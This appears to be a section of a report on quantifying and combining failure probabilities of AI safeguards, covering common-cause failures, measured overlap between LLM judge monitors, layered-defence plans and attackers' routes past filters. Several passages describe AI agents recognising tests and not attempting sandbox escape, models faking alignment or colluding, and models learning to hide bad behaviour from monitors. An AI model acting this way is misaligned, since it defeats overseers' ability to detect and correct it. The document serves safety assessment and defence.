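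C is the claim that the safeguard works, E₁ is the evidence behind the level and E₂ is the additional evidence. The left side shows how much E₂ increases confidence in the claim. If E₂ is already part of E₁, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay the same. E₂ increases confidence most when it would be surprising unless the claim were true. An attack by a new team with different methods can provide such evidence, but repeating an old test usually can't.

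### Attackers, updates and recognised tests

These estimates assume that a safeguard will be as likely to fail in future use as it was in tests. Attackers can make it fail more often even if the safeguard itself doesn't change. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of the methods for disguising a harmful request. An attacker who tries 100 independent methods has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and share it with others. The filter's failure rate against those attackers would rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Against such attackers, it would be more useful to measure how many hours skilled attackers need to find a working method.

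After an update to the guarded model, the analyst must also decide how much weight to give old results. Suppose three of the first ten tests with the company's new assistant had been misses. Pooling them with the 28 misses in 400 earlier tests would give an estimate of 7.6 per cent, far below the 30 per cent that testers later measured. Discarding the earlier tests would give 30 per cent, but from only ten results. Counting each earlier test as a tenth of a test would give 11.6 per cent. No formula can determine the right discount, because it depends on how far the new model differs from the old one in ways that affect the monitor.

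Evaluation awareness can also make a containment measure look stronger than it is. Suppose an AI agent fails to escape from a sandbox in 300 tests, but it recognised 240 of them as tests and made no serious attempt in those. Only the other 60 are informative, so the upper limit on the failure probability is about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers who don't know how many tests the agent recognised can't make this correction.

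Confidence intervals leave out all of these errors. An interval of 0 to 1 per cent describes the uncertainty from running only 300 tests, and the failure rate in use could be far outside it.

### Managing risk without probabilities

Some engineers respond to these problems by managing risk without estimating probabilities. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, make the case for systems built on language models. They describe the usual probabilistic calculation as a sum:

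R = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

R is the total risk per year, fᵢ is how often harmful event i happens in a year and cᵢ is the damage it does each time. The sum requires a list of every harmful event and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier argue that the list would be incomplete and the frequencies unreliable for these systems, particularly when adversaries adapt.

They propose choosing instead from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors, soldiers and others already use. Several don't require an estimate of the failure rate. A designer can put several different kinds of filter on a model's outputs, so a trick that gets past one may not get past the next. The system can also switch to a safe state, such as handing control to a person, whenever something unusual happens. Before release, the team can list the ways each component might fail and trace the effects.

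The evidence that this works on AI systems is limited. In 2025, Shi and Gutfraind applied the catalogue to a language-model system that sometimes invented facts. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the project had already considered or used another 31 per cent. Their study suggests that the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas reduced errors, and it didn't consider attackers.

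A common objection is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 million in benefits, and a failure of its safeguards would cause $1 billion in damage. If the company weighs benefits and damage by their expected value, releasing the model makes sense only if the probability of failure is below 1 per cent. A manager who approves the release but refuses to give a probability has acted as if it were below 1 per cent. Writing the figure down would at least let other people challenge it. Similarly, a company that permits release once every safeguard reaches level 6 accepts whatever failure rate safeguards at that level have.

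This is a good answer to the view that refusing to estimate is the cautious choice. But the decision implies only a limit on the probability, and calculating that limit requires putting a price on the damage. Nor is the decision evidence that the true probability is below 1 per cent. The classic basis for the objection is the statistician Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, but he had in mind what he called small worlds, in which people can list the possible outcomes in advance. Gutfraind and Bier argue that many practical risk problems don't fit that description. They accept that any risk problem can in theory be expressed in probabilities, and they expect risk managers to rely more on estimated frequencies as data accumulate.

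A company can use both approaches. In the example of the $10 million release, the 1 per cent limit means that testers would need about 300 independent attacks without a failure to support the decision with 95 per cent confidence, even assuming only one serious attack after release. Because real attackers may try methods that the testers did not, the company would also have reason to design the system so that a successful attack does much less than $1 billion in damage.

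## Combining failure probabilities across several safeguards

To combine the failure probabilities of several safeguards, an analyst needs to know whether one failure is enough to cause the harm or whether every safeguard has to fail. The analyst also needs to know how often the safeguards fail on the same occasions, which is much harder to find out.

### Series and parallel rules

Engineers describe components as being in series when all of them must work, and in parallel when any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't change the chance of another, the probability that the whole arrangement fails is:

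series: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

parallel: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an AI agent's monitor misses 7 per cent of dangerous commands, the messaging software loses 2 per cent of the monitor's alerts, and the engineers respond too late to 5 per cent of the alerts they receive. The alert chain fails if any of these steps fails, so it fails for 13.4 per cent of dangerous commands (1 − 0.93 × 0.98 × 0.95). If the agent also runs in a sandbox that fails to block 3 per cent of attempts to send data out, the data escapes only when the chain and the sandbox both fail, which happens in about 0.4 per cent of attempts.

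False alarms follow the series rule if any monitor can block an action. Ten monitors that each block 1 per cent of harmless actions would together block about 9.6 per cent of them, so adding monitors blocks more harmless actions even when it also catches more attacks.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates the appeal of parallel safeguards by comparing one technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, which is ten times worse than the single technique.

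### Bounds without independence

Even with no information about overlap, the separate probabilities limit the combined one.

| Arrangement | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series, in general | The largest single probability | The series formula | The sum of the probabilities, up to 1 |
| The alert chain | 7% | 13.4% | 14% |
| Parallel, in general | The sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative | The product | The smallest single probability |
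| Dung and Mai's ten techniques | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |

Parallel safeguards can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the upper limit is that safeguard's failure probability. The lower limit is 0, which applies if there is always at least one safeguard that catches what the others miss.

Assuming independence makes little difference for the alert chain, because the result must lie between 7 and 14 per cent. For the ten techniques, however, the highest possible failure probability is a billion times the figure calculated by assuming independence. An analyst who knows nothing about how their failures overlap can safely claim only that the combined failure probability is at most 0.1.

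### The common-cause share

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Two AI monitors could fail this way if they run on the same server or use the same language model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include them. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer, and that the other failures are independent. If each of n parallel layers fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

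βp + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

If two layers each fail with probability 0.1, and 20 per cent of that probability comes from a cause that defeats both, the probability that both fail is approximately 0.02 + 0.08², or 0.0264. If the layers failed independently, it would be 0.01.

| Layers, each with p = 0.1 | Independent | 10% common-cause share | 20% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
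| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0205 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

If the common cause accounts for 10 per cent of each layer's failures, it makes all the layers fail together with probability 0.01, and adding layers cannot bring the total failure probability below that. Almost all the benefit of adding layers comes from the second and third. Dung and Mai's ten techniques would then be no safer than the single technique that fails one time in 100.

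*SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered filters on generative AI, reaches the same conclusion in general form. If the probability of a common cause of failure is higher than the failure rate a company can accept, improving the layers in other ways won't be enough, and the company has to reduce that probability. *SAGE* recommends using different vendors, training data and types of input across the layers.

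Engineers can estimate the share for pumps and relays from years of operating records. For AI safeguards, a laboratory would usually have to run several of them on the same attacks and count how often they all fail.

### Measured overlap between AI safeguards

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that for generative systems "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tried to measure this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns that mark an action as suspicious, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

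| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor formula, the two judges' result corresponds to a common-cause share of about 46 per cent. Yang expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

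number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and even four count as fewer than two layers.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the others. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

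The evidence that the patterns and the judge fail almost independently is weaker than the evidence that the judges' failures overlap. It is based on only seven cases that both missed, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. Also, no attacker was adapting to the safeguards. The patterns missed 52.9 per cent of the actions in the one collection outside their usual subjects.

People's errors overlap too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve AI models, in which letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

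Safeguards that share no parts can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each of two filters misses 64 per cent of hard attacks and 4 per cent of easy ones. Each filter then misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent for attacks of the same difficulty, 4.2 per cent of attacks get past both filters (0.1 × 0.64² + 0.9 × 0.04²), rather than the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in the judges' errors came from difficulty; estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

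### One table for every safeguard

An analyst can also create dependence by using the same conversion table for every safeguard. Suppose a company's table gives safeguards at level 6 a failure probability of 0.1. Two of them in parallel would seem to fail together with probability 0.01.

But the company is unsure of the figure in its table. Suppose the true rate for level 6 is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, which average 0.1. Both safeguards fail with probability 0.0001 if the rate is 0.01, and 0.0361 if it is 0.19. The overall probability that both fail is the average of these two results, 0.0181, rather than the 0.01 obtained by squaring 0.1.

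This can happen even if the safeguards have nothing in common, because the dependence comes from what the analyst knows. If the first safeguard fails, the probability that the true failure rate is 0.19 rises from 50 to 95 per cent, so the analyst should expect the second to fail with probability 0.181 instead of 0.1.

For two parallel safeguards with the same uncertain rate, the general formula is:

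probability that both fail = (average rate)² + variance of the rate

In this example the variance is 0.0081, so the shared table has the same effect as a 10 per cent common-cause share. The error grows with the number of safeguards. For ten safeguards at level 6, the probability that they all fail is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, some 300 times the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Testing each safeguard separately removes most of this problem, because an error in one estimate no longer affects the others. Some of it remains if the same testers use the same attacks on every safeguard, because an attack they failed to think of would make all the measured failure rates too low.

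### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for overlap between techniques that nobody has yet tested together. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven general failure modes and considered whether each would affect RLHF and six other alignment techniques:

- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system guided by written principles gives some or all of the feedback
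- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, in which developers find and change a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
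- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and developers train stronger ones on the results

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
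| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
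| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They favour more work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Their table lists few failure modes for either, but both would be expensive. They also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both.

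Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They used arguments to assign failure modes to the techniques and gave no probabilities, so a common-cause share can't be calculated from their table. Two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail on different occasions. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that act after training.

The paper's text and table also disagree in places. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table says it isn't. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and the case for it is weaker.

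Their broader advice doesn't depend on these details. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of existing techniques. Suppose a company's current safeguard fails on 10 per cent of attacks. One possible addition fails on only 5 per cent, but both safeguards would fail on 4 per cent. Another fails on 30 per cent, independently of the current safeguard, so both would fail on only 3 per cent. The second addition is therefore the better choice, although it is far less reliable on its own.

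### Why readiness levels don't show overlap

A readiness level describes one safeguard in one use, so it does not measure how much that safeguard's failures overlap with another's. Two monitors at level 7 that each miss 10 per cent of attacks might miss exactly the same attacks or entirely different ones.

Integration readiness levels don't fill this gap, because they rate the links through which components work together. Two monitors with no link between them can still run on the same language model.

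Choosing safeguards by their readiness levels could even increase the overlap between their failure modes. A company that accepted only mature alignment techniques would probably choose RLHF and RLAIF, which developers already use, and reject debate and Scientist AI. In Dung and Mai's table, every failure mode of RLHF is also a failure mode of RLAIF.

### Plans that rely on layers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train the model well, with better oversight of its answers and training on the cases where oversight matters most. The second, in case this fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and use monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm.

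Two of their precautions would help keep safeguards independent. They suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The monitor would then miss the behaviour that training failed to remove. For tests against human misuse, they recommend separating the attack testers from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots.

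These precautions reduce the overlap but don't measure how much remains. For example, if developers used the same oversight method to train the model and to run the monitor, a flaw in that method could weaken both safeguards.

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" for early AI systems with roughly human-expert abilities. Developers would train a model, look for signs of misalignment with several methods at once, and return to an earlier stage of training if they found any. After release, they would keep monitoring the model. The researcher accepts that no single method is robust enough, but expects half a dozen well-built ones to be sufficient.

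The essay doesn't assume that the methods fail independently. It suggests that researchers deliberately build misaligned models, partly to find out where several methods might fail together. Testers who know all the methods would also try to create a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If the testers failed, the essay says, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because so many misaligned models are possible.

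Reusing the same checks is also a concern, because each new training attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass them all. According to the essay, an excellent set of checks could plausibly survive thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three might fail after a handful. The essay also includes a warning that the plan's main assumptions will probably start to fail once models reason much better than people.

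Evaluation awareness could be a common cause of failure in several of these checks. A model that recognised artificial tests could pass many behavioural tests, however much their scenarios differed. Examining the model's internals might still expose it, so adding such a check could help more than another behavioural test.

### Attackers choose the weakest path

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered defence to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. It supports the approach, but warns that layers are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. A combined failure probability is an average over some mix of events, and an attacker can change that mix.

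With the two filters described earlier, an attacker who learns which requests are hard can send only those. About 41 per cent would then get past both filters (0.64²), compared with an average of 4.2 per cent over all attacks.

An attacker can also choose another route to the same model. Suppose a company's public chatbot lets through 0.5 per cent of attacks, while its service for programmers has fewer filters and lets through 8 per cent. If 95 per cent of requests go to the chatbot, the average is about 0.9 per cent. But an attacker with access to both will use the service for programmers, so the relevant failure rate is at least 8 per cent, and adding another layer to the chatbot would not change it.

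Layers are also weaker if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose two filters each independently block 99 per cent of tricks. Finding a single trick that beats both would take about 10,000 attempts on average. If the error messages reveal which filter blocked a request, and the attacker can combine two tricks in one request, finding one trick for each filter would take only about 200 attempts.

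### What particle accelerators require of their barriers

Other fields have long protected dangerous systems with layers of safeguards. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. He writes that nobody can judge a set of barriers by counting them, and describes each barrier by five properties. The right-hand column applies these properties to an AI agent.

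| Property | At the accelerator | Question for an AI agent's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | How often the barrier fails when the machine needs it | What share of dangerous commands does it miss? |
| Response time | The barrier must act before the damage becomes unavoidable | Can it stop a command before the command takes effect? |
| Independence | Separate monitoring systems may rely on the same equipment to remove the beam | Do two monitors send their alerts to the same engineer? |
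| Diversity | Electrical signals, the beam's position and particle losses can all reveal a fault | Do the safeguards look at different kinds of evidence? |
| Testability | A full test includes the final protective action as well as the sensor | Does a staged dangerous command actually stop the agent? |

Sakharov gives a formula for two barriers that separates the common cause from the other failures:

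probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when it does not. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.01, their product is 0.0001. If c is 0.001, the probability that both barriers fail is about 0.0011, eleven times that product.

An accurate safeguard can be useless if the response is too slow. Sakharov adds up the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do, send the signal, act on it and reach a safe state. The total must be less than the time available. If an AI agent can delete a database in ten seconds and an engineer takes five minutes to answer an alert, the engineer will be too late even if the monitor never misses a command. For accelerator faults that develop too fast for any active response, engineers install absorbers that protect the equipment without needing a signal.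 Similarly, developers could remove the agent's permission to delete databases.

Sakharov treats independence, diversity and testability as qualitative, and doesn't combine the five properties into a score. He also insists that a component's independence depends on the other barriers and on the particular sequence of failures. Two AI monitors that use different language models might be independent when one model misreads a command, but not when a power cut shuts down the server they share. An assessor therefore has to check independence separately for each way the harm could happen, and check again when developers change anything the safeguards share.
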